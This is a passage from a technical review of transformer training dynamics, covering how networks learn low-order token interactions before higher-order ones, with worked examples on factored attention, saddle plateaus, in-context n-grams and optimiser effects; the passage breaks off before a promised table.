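Rende, Gerace and colleagues (2023) showed in *Mapping of attention mechanisms to a generalized Potts model* that this layer can match the two-body distribution from the first section exactly. When all tokens except the one at position $i$ are fixed, every term in the exponent that doesn't involve position $i$ is the same for all candidates, so it cancels when the probabilities are scaled to sum to one. The remaining terms give candidate $\alpha$ the score $-2\sum_j J_{ij}U(\alpha,s_j)$, where the 2 appears because the double sum counts each pair twice. This is the layer's formula with $A_{ij}=-2J_{ij}$ and $V=U$.

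With enough data, training also finds these values. The masked-token loss of a factored layer is identical to the pseudo-likelihood, an established criterion for estimating couplings, and minimizing it gives estimates that converge to the true couplings as the number of examples grows. In a test with 3,000 sequences of 20 tokens, one factored layer reached the lowest possible loss. One layer of ordinary attention did not, though three layers came closer. In ordinary attention, changing one context token also changes the weights on all the others, which is a disadvantage when the tokens' effects add up.

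### Two layers with a square between them

To get beyond pairs, Rende and colleagues stacked factored layers and squared the output of each layer before passing it on. In a two-layer network, the first layer computes a vector $z_j$ for each position $j$, with entries

$$z_j(\beta) = \sum_k A^{(1)}_{jk}\,V^{(1)}(\beta, s_k).$$

The network squares each entry and adds the result to the token's one-hot vector $x_j$, which reaches the second layer unchanged through a skip connection. The final scores are

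$$h_i(\alpha) = \sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}\sum_\beta V^{(2)}(\alpha,\beta)\,\big[x_j(\beta) + z_j(\beta)^2\big].$$

The part with $x_j$ is the one-layer formula again, so it has degree two. The three-token term comes from the square, which multiplies out to

$$z_j(\beta)^2 = \sum_{k,l} A^{(1)}_{jk}A^{(1)}_{jl}\,V^{(1)}(\beta,s_k)\,V^{(1)}(\beta,s_l).$$

Each term with $k \neq l$ depends jointly on two context tokens and, through the second layer, on the candidate. How strongly positions $i$, $k$ and $l$ interact depends on the sum $\sum_j A^{(2)}_{ij}A^{(1)}_{jk}A^{(1)}_{jl}$, so they interact only if the weights of both layers are nonzero.

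For tokens with values +1 and −1, squaring the sum of two tokens gives a constant plus twice their product, $(s_1+s_2)^2 = 2 + 2s_1s_2$. In the three-token language from the first section, a single factored layer can't get below a loss of 0.801 bits on the third token, because the best predictor that only adds separate effects is the bigram model. Two layers can represent the true probabilities and reach 0.756 bits.

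The same reasoning gives the limit for any depth. An attention layer only forms weighted sums, so it doesn't raise the number of context tokens in a product, but each squaring doubles that number. A network with $n$ layers has $n-1$ squarings and can therefore form products of up to $2^{n-1}$ context tokens. Counting the predicted token as well, the highest interaction degree is

$$2^{\,n-1}+1.$$

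| Factored layers | Highest interaction degree |
|---|---|
| 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 3 |
| 3 | 5 |
| 4 | 9 |
| 6 | 33 |

These are upper limits. Two matrices per layer can represent only some of the possible interactions among 33 tokens, those that products of the matrices' entries produce.

The rule also doesn't carry over to ordinary transformers. Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2025), in *A Theoretical Study of (Hyper) Self-Attention through the Lens of Interactions*, proved that one attention layer without the softmax can represent any sum of effects that each depend on the current token and one other token. In next-token prediction, such an effect already has degree three, because it also involves the next token. They also designed HyperAttention, a layer that captures interactions among three or more input tokens without added depth.

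### Training on four-token interactions

Rende and colleagues first tested their network on artificial data with a known interaction degree. They generated 25,600 sequences of 20 tokens, with a vocabulary of 10, from a distribution whose exponent contains only four-token interaction terms. They then trained networks of one, two and three factored layers. They also fitted models with the exact two-body, three-body and four-body formulas to the same data to get the lowest loss attainable at each degree.

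The one-layer network's loss levelled off at that of the best two-body model, and the two-layer network's loss levelled off at that of the best three-body model. The three-layer network's loss plateaued first at the two-body level and then at the three-body level before reaching the four-body level.

The layers also changed one after another, although gradient descent updated all of them at every step. The last layer changed first, as the network approached the two-body plateau. The middle layer changed next, which brought the loss down to the three-body level. The first layer hardly changed until near the end of training, when the network learned the four-token interactions.

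The "four-body" data also contain strong pairwise effects, which make this sequence more likely. The couplings are sums of products of four numbers, one for each token involved, and each number is 1 with probability 0.8 and 0 otherwise. Each number equals its average, 0.8, plus a deviation with a typical size of 0.4, so multiplying four of them gives terms with one, two, three and four deviations. A term with two deviations has a typical size of $0.8^2\times0.4^2$, or about 0.10, while the term with four has a typical size of $0.4^4$, or about 0.026. Any two positions also occur together with 153 different choices of the other two, and these contributions add up. The experiment therefore can't show whether the model learns pairwise interactions first because they involve fewer tokens or because their signal is larger. If the numbers averaged zero, as they would if each were 1 or −1 with equal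 probability, the pairwise effects would largely disappear, and there might be no useful two-body solution at which training could pause.

### Why the first layer starts late

To explain the order of the layers, Rende and colleagues analysed a two-layer network in which each token is a single real number instead of a vector. The network predicts $x_0$ from the other tokens. If $b_j$ are the second layer's weights and $a_{jl}$ the first layer's, the prediction is

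$$y = \sum_j b_j\,(x_j + \lambda_j^2), \qquad \lambda_j = \sum_l a_{jl}\,x_l.$$

Let $r = x_0 - y$ be the prediction error and $r^2/2$ the loss. With very small steps, gradient descent changes the weights at the rates

$$\dot b_j = \mathbb E\big[r\,(x_j+\lambda_j^2)\big], \qquad \dot a_{kl} = 2\,b_k\,\mathbb E\big[r\,\lambda_k\,x_l\big].$$

If all weights start at zero, the first layer's gradient is zero because both $b_k$ and $\lambda_k$ are zero. The second layer's gradient is $\mathbb E[x_0x_j]$, so this layer immediately starts to learn from pairwise correlations.

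In the transformer of Im and colleagues, the earlier matrices started to change as soon as the later ones were nonzero. But here the factor $\lambda_k$ remains zero however large $b_k$ becomes, so a first layer that starts at exactly zero stays at zero for any data. Real networks start from small random weights, so we need to know whether those weights grow or shrink.

While the first layer is negligible, the second follows the equation $\dot b = h - Cb$, where $h_j = \mathbb E[x_0x_j]$ and $C_{jl} = \mathbb E[x_jx_l]$. Its weights converge exponentially to $C^{-1}h$, the coefficients of the best linear predictor. These coefficients depend only on averages of pairwise products.

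For Gaussian data with mean zero, the linear prediction is the best one. The first layer can add only squared terms, which don't correlate with the linear prediction's error because the average product of any three coordinates of such data is zero. Any contribution from the first layer therefore raises the loss. Rende and colleagues conclude that, with even a tiny penalty on large weights, the only stable outcome is a first layer of zeros. In their simulations with two-body data, the first layer's weights shrank to zero.

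Other data can make that point unstable. For small first-layer weights, the equations above reduce to

$$\dot a_{kl} \approx 2\,b_k\sum_m \mathbb E[r\,x_l\,x_m]\;a_{km}.$$

If the error of the pairwise fit still correlates with the product of two context tokens, the average $\mathbb E[r\,x_l\,x_m]$ is nonzero, and small weights can reinforce one another and grow exponentially. Rende and colleagues derived a condition of this kind for the special case where each position starts with a small weight on itself.

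The three-token language, without its constant term, shows how this works. The average of the third token is then $0.3\,s_2 + 0.2\,s_1s_2$. The second layer learns the first part and sets $b_2$ to 0.3. The remaining error correlates with $s_1s_2$ at 0.2, so the two first-layer weights at position 2 change as

$$\dot a_{21} = 0.12\,a_{22}, \qquad \dot a_{22} = 0.12\,a_{21}.$$

From almost any small starting values, they grow towards a common value. Then $\lambda_2$ is proportional to $s_1+s_2$, and its square contains the missing product $s_1s_2$.

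The growth rate of 0.12 contains $b_2$ as a factor. Without the pairwise term in the data, $b_2$ would start close to zero, and both layers would initially change at rates proportional to products of two small weights. So in this network, learning the pairwise term first speeds up learning of the three-token term.

The analysis is meant to explain the experiment, but its model differs greatly from the experiment's network, which has vectors for tokens, a softmax output and a third layer. The equations also don't predict how long each plateau lasts or how many examples each degree requires.

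### Making clones of real text

Nobody knows the true interactions in natural text, so Rende and colleagues couldn't calculate the best loss at each degree as they had for the artificial data. Instead, they made synthetic copies of limited degree, called clones, by training factored networks with two, four and six layers on TinyStories and generating new text from each. By the depth rule, these clones have maximum degrees of 3, 9 and 33.

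The vocabulary contained 10,000 tokens, so a full value matrix would have needed 100 million weights per layer. Rende and colleagues replaced it with the product of two narrower matrices, with 8 million weights in total. They also normalised the activations to keep training stable. Normalisation divides by a quantity that can depend on many tokens, so it may introduce interactions above the stated degree.

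Generating text from a masked model is harder than from a model that predicts the next token. The network estimates each token from all the others, and these estimates may not be consistent with any single distribution over whole sequences. Rende and colleagues therefore used the network's scores to define such a distribution and sampled from it with the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm. They started from 620 sequences of 128 tokens from the TinyStories test set. At each step, the algorithm hid one token, drew a replacement from the network's prediction, and accepted or rejected it based on the score of the whole sequence. They ran 2,560 steps per sequence, or 20 for each position.

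The samples show what low-degree text looks like. The two-layer clone turned a story about a restless cat named Max into one about a boy named Timmy, with the passage "He was very hungry lion the with not could play the ball". Neighbouring words often fit together, but the sentence as a whole doesn't make sense. An ordinary BERT model, a transformer trained to predict masked tokens, produced a grammatical sample about a puppy named Max.

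Sampling started from real stories, so some of their higher-degree structure may have survived in the clones. All the printed samples keep the original's opening phrase and its "One day" in the same place, though both phrases are very common in children's stories. Rende and colleagues found that a standard transformer had similar losses on clones made with 20 and 70 steps per position, but they still regard leftover correlations as the main limitation of their method.

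### When the loss on each clone levels off

Rende and colleagues ran the test on an ordinary transformer, a four-layer BERT. They trained it on the original TinyStories and measured its loss on each clone during training. The loss plateaued for about 5,000 steps and then dropped quickly. For about another 1,000 steps it was almost the same on every clone, and then the curves separated. On the degree-3 clone the loss changed little after 10,000 steps, while on the degree-9 clone it improved until about step 30,000. On the degree-33 clone, and on text sampled from another BERT, it was still falling when training ended at 100,000 steps.

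The pattern was similar on WikiText-103, with a vocabulary of only 500 tokens. BERT's loss was about the same on all the clones for about 20 passes through the data. It levelled off after about 60 passes on the clones with low-degree interactions but kept improving on text with high-degree interactions. A two-layer GPT-Neo, which predicts the next token as most current language models do, showed the same pattern much sooner on TinyStories. Its loss levelled off within 500 steps on the low-degree clones and kept falling on the others. The GPT-Neo result was consistent across random seeds, whereas the five BERT runs all started from the same weights.

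The order in which the curves level off is weaker evidence for sequential learning than it looks. A hypothetical learner that strengthens all three terms of the three-token language together has no stages. The table gives its loss on the third token, in bits, for the original language and for bigram text, which lacks the three-token term.

| Strength of all three terms | Loss on bigram text | Loss on original language |
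|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.866 | 0.835 |
| 80% | 0.833 | 0.775 |
| 90% | 0.835 | 0.762 |
| 100% | 0.852 | 0.756 |

Between 80% and 90%, the loss on bigram text no longer improves, while the loss on the original language is still falling. There is less to learn from text with fewer interactions, so its loss curve flattens earlier even for this learner.

The early overlap of BERT's curves is more informative. The learner in the table already has different losses on the two texts at half strength, whereas a learner that uses no interactions above degree two would have the same loss on both, as the bigram model does. BERT's loss fell substantially while the curves still overlapped, which suggests it was relying on statistics common to all the clones. But on TinyStories this phase lasted only about 1,000 steps after the initial plateau, and much of the improvement may have come from single-token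 frequencies.

The experiment also has no clone of degree two. Interactions of degrees one, two and three all occur in the lowest-degree clone, so the results can't show whether BERT or GPT-Neo learned pairs before triples. They do show a difference between text limited to roughly three-token interactions and text with interactions of much higher degree.

### Interactions measured inside the network

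Rende and colleagues appear to have been the first to track interaction degree while transformers learned to predict text. *Two-Phase Dynamics of Interactions Explains the Starting Point of a DNN Learning* (2024) had already described how interaction order changes in other networks during training. *Towards the Dynamics of a DNN Learning Symbolic Interactions* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) included BERT models that classified the sentiment of film reviews.

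This group measured interactions in the network's output, not in the data. For two tokens, they took the output with both visible, subtracted the output with each one visible alone, and added the output with neither. The result is zero if the tokens' effects add up. A similar alternating sum isolates the joint effect of any larger set.

Before training, the networks contained mostly interactions of medium order, which came from their random weights. In the first phase of training, these faded while low-order interactions grew. In the second phase, the networks learned interactions of increasing order while a gap opened between the training and test losses. *Revisiting Generalization Power of a DNN in Terms of Symbolic Interactions* (2025) extended the analysis to a larger variety of interactions and to BERT-Medium.

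An ordinary network can therefore begin with useless higher-order interactions that training has to remove, whereas the factored network with near-zero weights begins without any. Ren and colleagues also associate the later rise in interaction order with overfitting, while BERT in the clone experiments kept improving on high-degree text that it hadn't trained on. The two findings are compatible because a classifier can fit a small labelled dataset with complex patterns that don't recur elsewhere, so a late rise in interaction order is not always progress.

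### Does the last layer always learn first?

In the factored network, an earlier layer became active each time the degree rose. *Fundamental limits of learning in sequence multi-index models and deep attention networks* (Troiani, Cui and colleagues, 2025) found a similar order in networks whose attention weights do depend on the tokens. The data come from a "teacher" network with random weights, and a learner with the same architecture has to recover those weights from examples. The tokens are random Gaussian vectors with $D$ entries. Although the network has several layers, its output depends on the input only through a few projections, one set per layer. Such a function is called a sequence multi-index model, and its simple form lets researchers calculate how many examples each layer requires.

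For two layers and sequences of two tokens, an efficient algorithm called approximate message passing can learn nothing about either layer with fewer than about $0.14D$ examples, where $D$ is the number of entries per token. It begins to recover the last layer above that number, and the first layer above about $0.79D$. Giving the algorithm strong hints about the true weights at the start didn't change the result, which suggests that no other method could do better. If so, the first layer would be learned after the last because the examples contain less usable information about it, and not only because gradient descent is slow to reach it.

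Troiani and colleagues saw the same order during training. With a fixed set of examples, both message passing and SGD recovered the last layer almost completely before they made progress on the first. But with three layers, the first two had the same threshold and improved together. The one-by-one activation in the factored network may therefore depend on its squaring steps. The multi-index analysis also doesn't assign an interaction degree to each layer, so it supports the order of the layers but not of the degrees.

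Han and Ghoshdastidar (2026) prove in *Training Dynamics of Transformers on Unbounded Inputs* that the order in which weights are trained can be essential. They trained a one-layer transformer to decide whether a string contains a particular symbol, without telling it which one. The transformer solves the task after one gradient step on the output weights, then one on the attention weights, then further training of the output weights. If the attention step comes first, no amount of later training on the output weights can solve the task for every possible symbol. The attention weights need a useful output layer to learn what to attend to, as in the induction-head experiments of Bietti and colleagues.

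On real text, the earlier attention layer can learn first instead. Troiani and colleagues trained two attention layers and a readout layer to classify questions from the TREC dataset, using token vectors from a trained BERT. The first attention layer approached its final weights before the second. They leave the reason open. In *Learning Pseudorandom Numbers with Transformers* (2025), the embeddings of a three-layer transformer also became usable first, and the deeper layers changed faster afterwards.

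Hierarchical data give a reason to expect such cases. If tokens form small groups, and those form larger groups, a later layer can't combine the small groups until an earlier layer has recognised them. *Provable Learning of Random Hierarchy Models and Hierarchical Shallow-to-Deep Chaining* (2026) proves that a deep convolutional network can learn data of this kind layer by layer, starting from the input. In the factored network, by contrast, skip connections give the last layer direct access to the original tokens, so it can learn pairwise effects without relying on earlier layers.

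In *How Transformers Learn Structured Data* (2024), Garnier-Brun, Mézard and colleagues trained four-layer transformers on hierarchical sequences of 16 tokens. The networks' predictions first matched those of an exact algorithm limited to short-range correlations, then those of versions that included longer and longer ranges. In these data, longer-range correlations also involve larger groups of tokens, so range and interaction degree rise together. *Unlearnable phases of matter* (2026) argues that transformers favour low-degree interactions whether or not the tokens are close together, but testing this requires data in which distance and degree vary independently.

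The available evidence on depth in large language models concerns interactions among layers. In *Functional Depth Is Learned*, Kim and Lim (2026) measured how much of a layer's output exists only when a whole group of adjacent layers is active, using the same kind of alternating sum as Ren and colleagues. In Pythia-410M, between initialisation and step 64,000, the size of this joint part relative to the last layer's output rose from 0.35 to 0.62 for pairs of layers and from 0.02 to 0.98 for groups of six. It also rose for every group size in six other models. One would expect this if transformers build higher-degree interactions by combining layers, as the factored network does. But layers can also depend on one another while processing a single token, so the measurements don't show that the number of interacting tokens rose.

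## Why training pauses at lower-order solutions

A learner with one weight for each term of the coin-flip language fits all the terms at the same pace, so it never pauses. But a transformer has to represent a combination of three tokens using several weights in different layers, and each of these learns very slowly while the others are close to zero. In the factored networks of Rende and colleagues, for example, the layers became active one after another, with plateaus in between.

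### A product of two small weights

A pause appears as soon as one term of the coin-flip language depends on two weights. Let the score of +1 be

$$f = w_0 + w_1 s_2 + u\,v\,s_1 s_2,$$

where the product $uv$ replaces the single weight on $s_1s_2$. As before, gradient descent pushes the coefficient of $s_1s_2$ upwards by 0.1. By the chain rule, $u$ receives this push multiplied by $v$, and $v$ receives it multiplied by $u$. While the product is small,

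$$\dot u = 0.1\,v, \qquad \dot v = 0.1\,u.$$

If both weights start at 0.01, they grow together as $0.01\,e^{0.1t}$, where $t$ is again the number of steps times the learning rate. At that rate they would reach 1 after $\ln(100)/0.1$, or about 46 time units, but the growth slows once the term begins to fit. The product gets halfway to its final value after a little over 40 units, while the weight on $s_2$, which gradient descent trains directly, gets halfway in three or four.

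The loss therefore plateaus at the bigram loss, staying within 0.003 bits of 0.801 from about time 15 to time 25 before dropping again. The push stays at 0.1 throughout. A bigram model's predictions don't depend on $s_1$, so fitting them doesn't reduce the correlation between the remaining errors and $s_1s_2$. But the push has little effect while it is multiplied by a tiny weight. If $u$ and $v$ were exactly zero, neither would ever change, and the bigram solution would be a stationary point, specifically a saddle, because raising both weights together lowers the loss.

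This also explains the case that signal size couldn't, in which the coefficient of $s_2$ is 0.1 and that of $s_1s_2$ is 0.4. The weights $u$ and $v$ then grow at rate 0.2 and would take 23 time units to reach 1, while the $s_2$ weight still gets halfway in about three. The network learns the lower-order term first despite its weaker signal, because that term depends on a single weight rather than a product of two.

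However, the calculation assumes that higher orders require multiplying more small weights together, and low orders have an advantage only if this is true. If the network also had to build the $s_2$ term from two weights that start at 0.01, those weights would grow at rate 0.05 and need 92 time units, so the three-token term would come first. When the assumption holds, the advantage is large, as shown by the following times, which assume a push of 0.1 and starting values of 0.01 and ignore the slowdown near the end.

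| Number of small weights in the product | Time until each weight reaches 1 |
|---|---|
| 1 | 10 |
| 2 | 46 |
| 3 | 990 |
| 4 | 50,000 |

Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, prove that the time a fully connected network with smooth activation functions takes to leave its initial plateau depends on how many layers start with small weights. If the first $r$ layers start at a small scale $\varepsilon$ and the rest at a scale of about one, this time doesn't depend on $\varepsilon$ for $r=1$, grows as $\log(1/\varepsilon)$ for $r=2$, and grows as $\varepsilon^{-(r-2)}$ for larger $r$. The total depth changes only the constants.

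The theorem gives the length of the first plateau but does not establish the order in which the network learns features. It requires the target to correlate with individual input coordinates, so it does not cover a pure product such as $s_1s_2$. When the network has a single output, it begins learning several features of the target together, in fixed proportions, as it leaves the plateau.

### In-context Markov chains

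Transformers show clear pauses in training on the in-context task of Edelman and colleagues, in which every sequence comes from its own random table of transition probabilities. Each table defines a Markov chain, a process in which the next token depends only on the current one. Most of their models had two attention layers with one head each, no feed-forward layers, and a vocabulary of only two or three tokens.

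The loss fell quickly, barely changed for a long time, and then fell quickly again to nearly the best possible value. The researchers measured how far the models' predictions were from three strategies: guessing uniformly, counting how often each token had occurred in the sequence (unigram), and counting which tokens had followed the current one (bigram). The models started at the uniform guess, stayed very close to the unigram strategy throughout the plateau, and switched to the bigram strategy during the second drop, when the attention patterns of the two layers also became those of an induction head. A one-layer transformer never switched to the bigram strategy, even with ten times as much training.

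Edelman and colleagues tested whether the unigram solution helps or hinders a model in finding the bigram solution. They trained transformers only on "doubly stochastic" chains with four tokens, in which all tokens are equally common in the long run, so counting frequencies is no better than guessing. The transformers had no unigram plateau, yet they still learned the induction head and also did well on ordinary random chains. The bigram solution can therefore form without a unigram solution before it.

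The researchers then mixed in sequences of independent tokens, which made up a quarter of the mixture. The unigram strategy is optimal for these sequences. The comparison counted only the doubly stochastic sequences each model had seen, so the independent ones were extra data. Even so, across ten random seeds, the models trained on the mixture took longer to form the induction head, although they ended with a slightly lower loss.

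This is good evidence that the lower-order solution can delay learning of the higher-order one. In the staircase targets of Abbe and colleagues, by contrast, learning a low-order term reduces the leap to the next. The mixture may also be harder because the best predictor for it has to identify which kind of sequence it is given. But that wouldn't explain a second experiment, in which Edelman and colleagues varied the usefulness of unigrams gradually, without combining two kinds of chain. Training was again fastest, with no long plateau, when the unigram signal was weak.

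A simplified model shows how the two layers hold each other up. It gives token $s$ the score

$$f_s = \sum_i \mathbb 1[x_i = s]\sum_j a_j\, W(x_T, x_{i-j}).$$

Here $x_T$ is the current token, and $a_j$ is the weight the first layer gives to the token $j$ places back. The $a_j$ come from a softmax over trainable numbers $v_j$. The table $W$ stands in for the second layer and determines which tokens the current one matches. If all entries of $W$ are equal, the model counts unigrams. If $W$ matches each token only with itself and $a_1$ is 1, the model counts bigrams.

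When all parameters start at zero, the first gradient step changes only $W$, because the gradient for $v$ contains $W$ as a factor. Edelman and colleagues proved that this step gives $W$ two parts, a constant that produces the unigram solution and a diagonal that matches each token with itself. The diagonal helps little while the first layer averages over all earlier positions, but it gives that layer a nonzero gradient. In the next step, the weight on the previous position grows the most. This second change needs a much larger step size than the first, which fits the long plateau. The proof covers chains with two tokens, and mixtures of doubly stochastic and independent sequences with more tokens.

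Transformers with three heads per layer, trained on in-context trigrams, moved from uniform guesses to unigram, then bigram, then trigram predictions. One first-layer head learned to attend one place back and another two places back. Models with a single first-layer head got stuck at the bigram loss, though later work showed that one head can be enough with longer training.

### Why the gradient vanishes there

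Varre and colleagues explain these plateaus by constructing the lower-order solutions inside a transformer and calculating the gradient at each. As described in the first section, their $k$-gram estimator finds earlier places in the input that match the last $k-1$ tokens and counts what came next. A simplified transformer with two attention layers can compute it:

- In the first layer, head $h$ copies the token $h$ places back, so each position carries a record of the tokens before it.
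- The second layer compares the most recent tokens with the record at every earlier position. Its attention score is a constant $c$ times the number of tokens that match.
- The output is the average of the tokens at the positions that receive attention. If $c$ is large, only complete matches count, because a single mismatch reduces the attention weight by a factor of $e^{-c}$.

On the earlier input a b a c a b a, a network with two heads looks for tokens preceded by "b a", finds only c, and predicts c. With the second head switched off, it looks for tokens preceded by "a" and gives the bigram estimate from the first section. In general, switching off every head that looks $k$ or more places back turns the $n$-gram estimator into a $k$-gram estimator. A switched-off head outputs zero, and the second layer gives no weight to its part of the record.

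For any weight $\theta_i$, the gradient is again an average of the residual times a second factor, here the weight's effect on the log-probabilities:

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \theta_i} = \mathbb E \sum_s \big(p_\theta(s\mid x) - p(s\mid x)\big)\,\frac{\partial \log p_\theta(s\mid x)}{\partial \theta_i}.$$

Suppose that, at some setting of the weights, the last factor depends only on the most recent $k-1$ tokens and the chain that generated the sequence. Then we can average the residual over all the earlier tokens before multiplying. If the model predicts the true $k$-gram probabilities, this average is zero, and so is the gradient.

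The coin-flip language gives a small example of this. After $s_2=+1$, the bigram model gives +1 a probability of 0.85, while the true probability is 0.95 or 0.75, depending on $s_1$. The residuals, −0.10 and +0.10, cancel. A direct weight on $s_1s_2$ would still have a gradient, because its effect changes sign with $s_1$, so the residuals no longer cancel. But the weights $u$ and $v$ have no gradient when both are zero, because changing only one of them doesn't change the predictions. Whether a lower-order solution is stationary therefore depends on both the data and how the network builds its predictions.

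A deactivated head works like the pair $u$ and $v$. Changing its output has no effect while the second layer's weights on that output are zero, and changing those weights has no effect while the head outputs zero. The softmax derivative is also close to zero wherever the attention weight is, so only positions that match the recent $k-1$ tokens contribute to the gradient.

For real sequences, the cancellation is only approximate. The theorem bounds the size of the gradient by two terms. The first comes from the error of estimating probabilities by counting in a finite input. The second comes from attention that isn't perfectly concentrated, and is of order $T\sqrt c\,e^{-c}$ for inputs of length $T$. Both vanish as the input length and $c$ go to infinity together, so the paper calls the solutions near-stationary. Because of the exponential, $c$ doesn't need to be very large, but the input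 does need to be long. Varre and colleagues note that it is unclear which estimator a transformer learns from short inputs, even at the end of training.

Their experiment is far from that limit. They trained the simplified transformer on trigram sequences of 32 tokens with a vocabulary of five. There are 25 possible pairs of preceding tokens, so the average pair occurs only about once per sequence, and trigram counts are very unreliable. Training still went through clear stages. At first, both first-layer heads attended equally to all earlier tokens. During a later plateau, both attended to the previous token and the model acted as a bigram estimator. Finally, one head shifted its attention to the token two places back, and the loss dropped to its final level.

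At the bigram plateau, then, both heads were active and did the same job. The construction isn't unique, and the paper's appendix gives a symmetry argument that solutions with duplicated heads are also near-stationary.

The theorem concerns points in the space of weights. It doesn't prove that training must come close to any of them, or establish how long training would stay there or in what order it would reach them. A network can avoid them. In Chen, Sheen and colleagues' study of the same task, the first-layer heads attended to different positions from the start, which removed the stages, according to Varre and colleagues.

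The theorem also doesn't explain why models use nearer tokens first. In these data, the token two places back is as informative on average as the previous one, because the transition tables are random. The appendix extends the argument to estimators that match any selection of earlier tokens, including one that skips the nearest, although the construction for these estimators works only for fixed-length inputs. So a solution that ignores the previous token can be as stationary as the bigram solution.

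The reason for that restriction suggests why the heads learned to attend to the previous token. To predict the next token from the one two places before it, the network must compare the token before the current one with the tokens two places before each earlier position, so the last position must attend a different distance back from all the others. For an ordinary bigram, no head has to retrieve the current token because it is already available. The preference for near tokens may again reflect how hard the circuit is to build.

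### Few active heads as a measure of simplicity

Duplicated and deactivated heads are special cases of a pattern that occurs in many architectures. In *Saddle-to-Saddle Dynamics Explains A Simplicity Bias Across Neural Network Architectures*, Zhang, Saxe and Latham (2025) consider any layer whose output is a sum over similar units, such as neurons, convolutional filters or attention heads. They call a function simple if the architecture can express it with few units.

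If a narrow network has a stationary point, a wider network has stationary points that compute the same function. Adding a unit with all its weights at zero gives one, provided that such a unit outputs zero, and so does replacing a unit with two copies that split its output. The best solution with one head therefore remains a stationary point in a network with twenty heads, where it is usually a saddle.

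Gradient descent can also follow paths from one of these points to the next. Two units with identical weights receive identical gradients and stay identical, and a unit with all its weights at zero stays at zero. A wide network whose units meet these conditions behaves exactly like a narrower one. If training leaves a one-unit saddle close to a path where the network behaves like a two-unit network, it will approach the best two-unit solution, pause there, and then start using a third unit.

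Real weights never lie exactly on these paths, but Zhang and colleagues identify two mechanisms that keep training close to them. Both rely on small initial weights.

In linear networks, training pauses because the patterns in the data differ in strength, and all units grow fastest along the strongest ones. If two patterns have strengths of 0.2 and 0.1 and the units start at 0.01 along both, they have reached only 0.1 along the weaker pattern when they reach 1 along the stronger one. If the strengths are equal, the units reach 1 along both patterns at the same time, and the plateau between them disappears.

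In attention layers without the softmax, training pauses because the heads' starting weights differ by chance. A head's output contains a product of its key, query and value weights, so larger weights grow faster in relative terms. The equation $\dot v = v^2$ describes this growth. If one head starts at 0.010 and another at 0.009, the second has reached only 0.08 when the first reaches 1. Equal signals in the data shorten the pauses but don't remove them. Adding heads also shortens them, because the largest starting values are then closer together, but adding neurons to a linear network makes little difference. Simulations confirmed these predictions.

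Larger random initial weights shorten the plateaus in both cases, and large enough weights generally eliminate them. This could be one reason the loss in real pretraining falls smoothly. Plateaus can still occur with large initial weights if those weights are made up of only a few patterns. Linear networks that started this way skipped the first plateau but paused later. The theory of the dynamics covers two-layer networks, and Zhang and colleagues offer simulations and a conjecture for deeper ones.

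None of this involves interaction degree, but the two kinds of simplicity coincide in the network of Varre and colleagues because each first-layer head can fetch only one earlier token. A $k$-gram estimator compares two sets of $k-1$ tokens and also involves the token that followed the earlier set and the token to predict, so its interaction degree is $2k$. Unigrams need no such heads and have degree 2, bigrams need one and have degree 4, and trigrams need two and have degree 6. Recruiting heads one at a time therefore raises the degree by two with each head.

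In other networks, the number of units is largely unrelated to the degree of the interactions they learn. A table of corpus bigrams contains only pairwise interactions, but it usually consists of many separate patterns, and a linear network needs a unit for each. Conversely, a single neuron that squares $s_1+s_2$ already contains the product $s_1s_2$. A network made of such units could add one unit at a time and still learn a strong three-token pattern before a weak bigram pattern. Likewise, in attention without the softmax, every head in a layer contributes products of the same degree, so activating more heads adds detail without adding higher-order interactions.

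Saddle-to-saddle learning therefore explains why networks learn shorter n-grams first only where each new unit brings in one more token. That is plausible for in-context n-grams, but the connection is much weaker for corpus statistics, which make up much of what a language model learns early on.

### How much depends on the optimiser

All these growth rates are for plain gradient descent, in which a weight with a tiny gradient changes in tiny steps. Most language models are trained with other optimisers. Muon, which has become popular because it trains quickly, works on whole weight matrices. It takes the update that gradient descent with momentum would make, splits it into separate patterns, and gives them all roughly the same strength.

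In *To Use or not to Use Muon*, Dragutinović, Zhang and Ranganath (2026) analysed a simplified version of the Muon optimiser without momentum. This version avoids the saddles that slow down gradient descent. In a two-layer linear network, it learns all patterns at the same speed, so it finishes learning the weaker ones first because they have less far to go. In an attention layer without softmax, it learns all the heads together instead of one at a time. The proof for attention assumes as many heads as input dimensions and initial weights already aligned with the patterns in the data.

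In the coin-flip language, simplified Muon nearly eliminates the gap between 3 and 40 time units. If each weight is its own one-by-one matrix, simplified Muon moves it at a constant speed, whatever the size of its gradient. With a speed of 1 and the approximate final values from the gradient calculation, the $s_2$ weight takes 0.6 time units to reach 0.6, and the weights $u$ and $v$ take 0.62 time units to go from 0.01 to about 0.63.

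Dragutinović and colleagues also compared full Muon with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) in networks that they couldn't analyse exactly. They trained a convolutional network on images of handwritten digits in which the position of one bright pixel also identified the digit. The SGD-trained network relied on shape alone for much longer than the Muon-trained network, which learned to use both cues early. In another experiment, they trained a two-layer transformer to count around a circle of eight numbers in steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3. The SGD-trained model did almost as well on steps of −2, which weren't in the training data, as on steps of 2. The Muon-trained model did poorly on steps of −2, and its solution was spread more evenly over its two heads.

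None of the experiments measured the order in which language models learn n-grams, so these results don't show that Muon changes it. Dragutinović and colleagues say they haven't determined what Muon does at larger scale. They also point out that nobody yet knows how to train large models stably with SGD, the optimiser for which the saddle theory works best.

Adam is in between. It rescales the step for each weight, which should help weights with small gradients, but Edelman and colleagues and Varre and colleagues used Adam or a close variant and still found long plateaus. A likely reason is that Adam divides by the typical size of a weight's gradient, which includes random variation between batches. If the average gradient is small compared with that variation, the weight still makes slow progress. Plateaus can therefore occur without plain gradient descent, although the figure of 46 time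 units applies only to plain gradient descent.

Training a language model with Muon could also test this explanation. If the model still matched unigrams first, then bigrams and then trigrams, slow escape from saddles could hardly be the main cause of that order, and the more likely cause would be the text itself. If the peaks moved closer together or changed places, much of the order would come from how networks are trained.

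## How the data favour low-order statistics

The text alone could produce this learning order, even if the network and optimiser had no bias towards it. An ideal statistician who read the corpus once and always made the best prediction from the text read so far would also rely on token frequencies first and on longer contexts later. Long contexts recur too rarely for early estimates to be reliable, and each further token of context tends to lower the loss by less than the one before.

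### How often a context recurs

With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, about the size of GPT-2's, there are 50,000 possible contexts of one token, 2.5 billion of two tokens and about 10¹⁴ of three. Pythia trained on about two million tokens per step, or about 200 million in its first hundred steps. The table shows how often each context would have occurred in those steps if all contexts of the same length were equally common.

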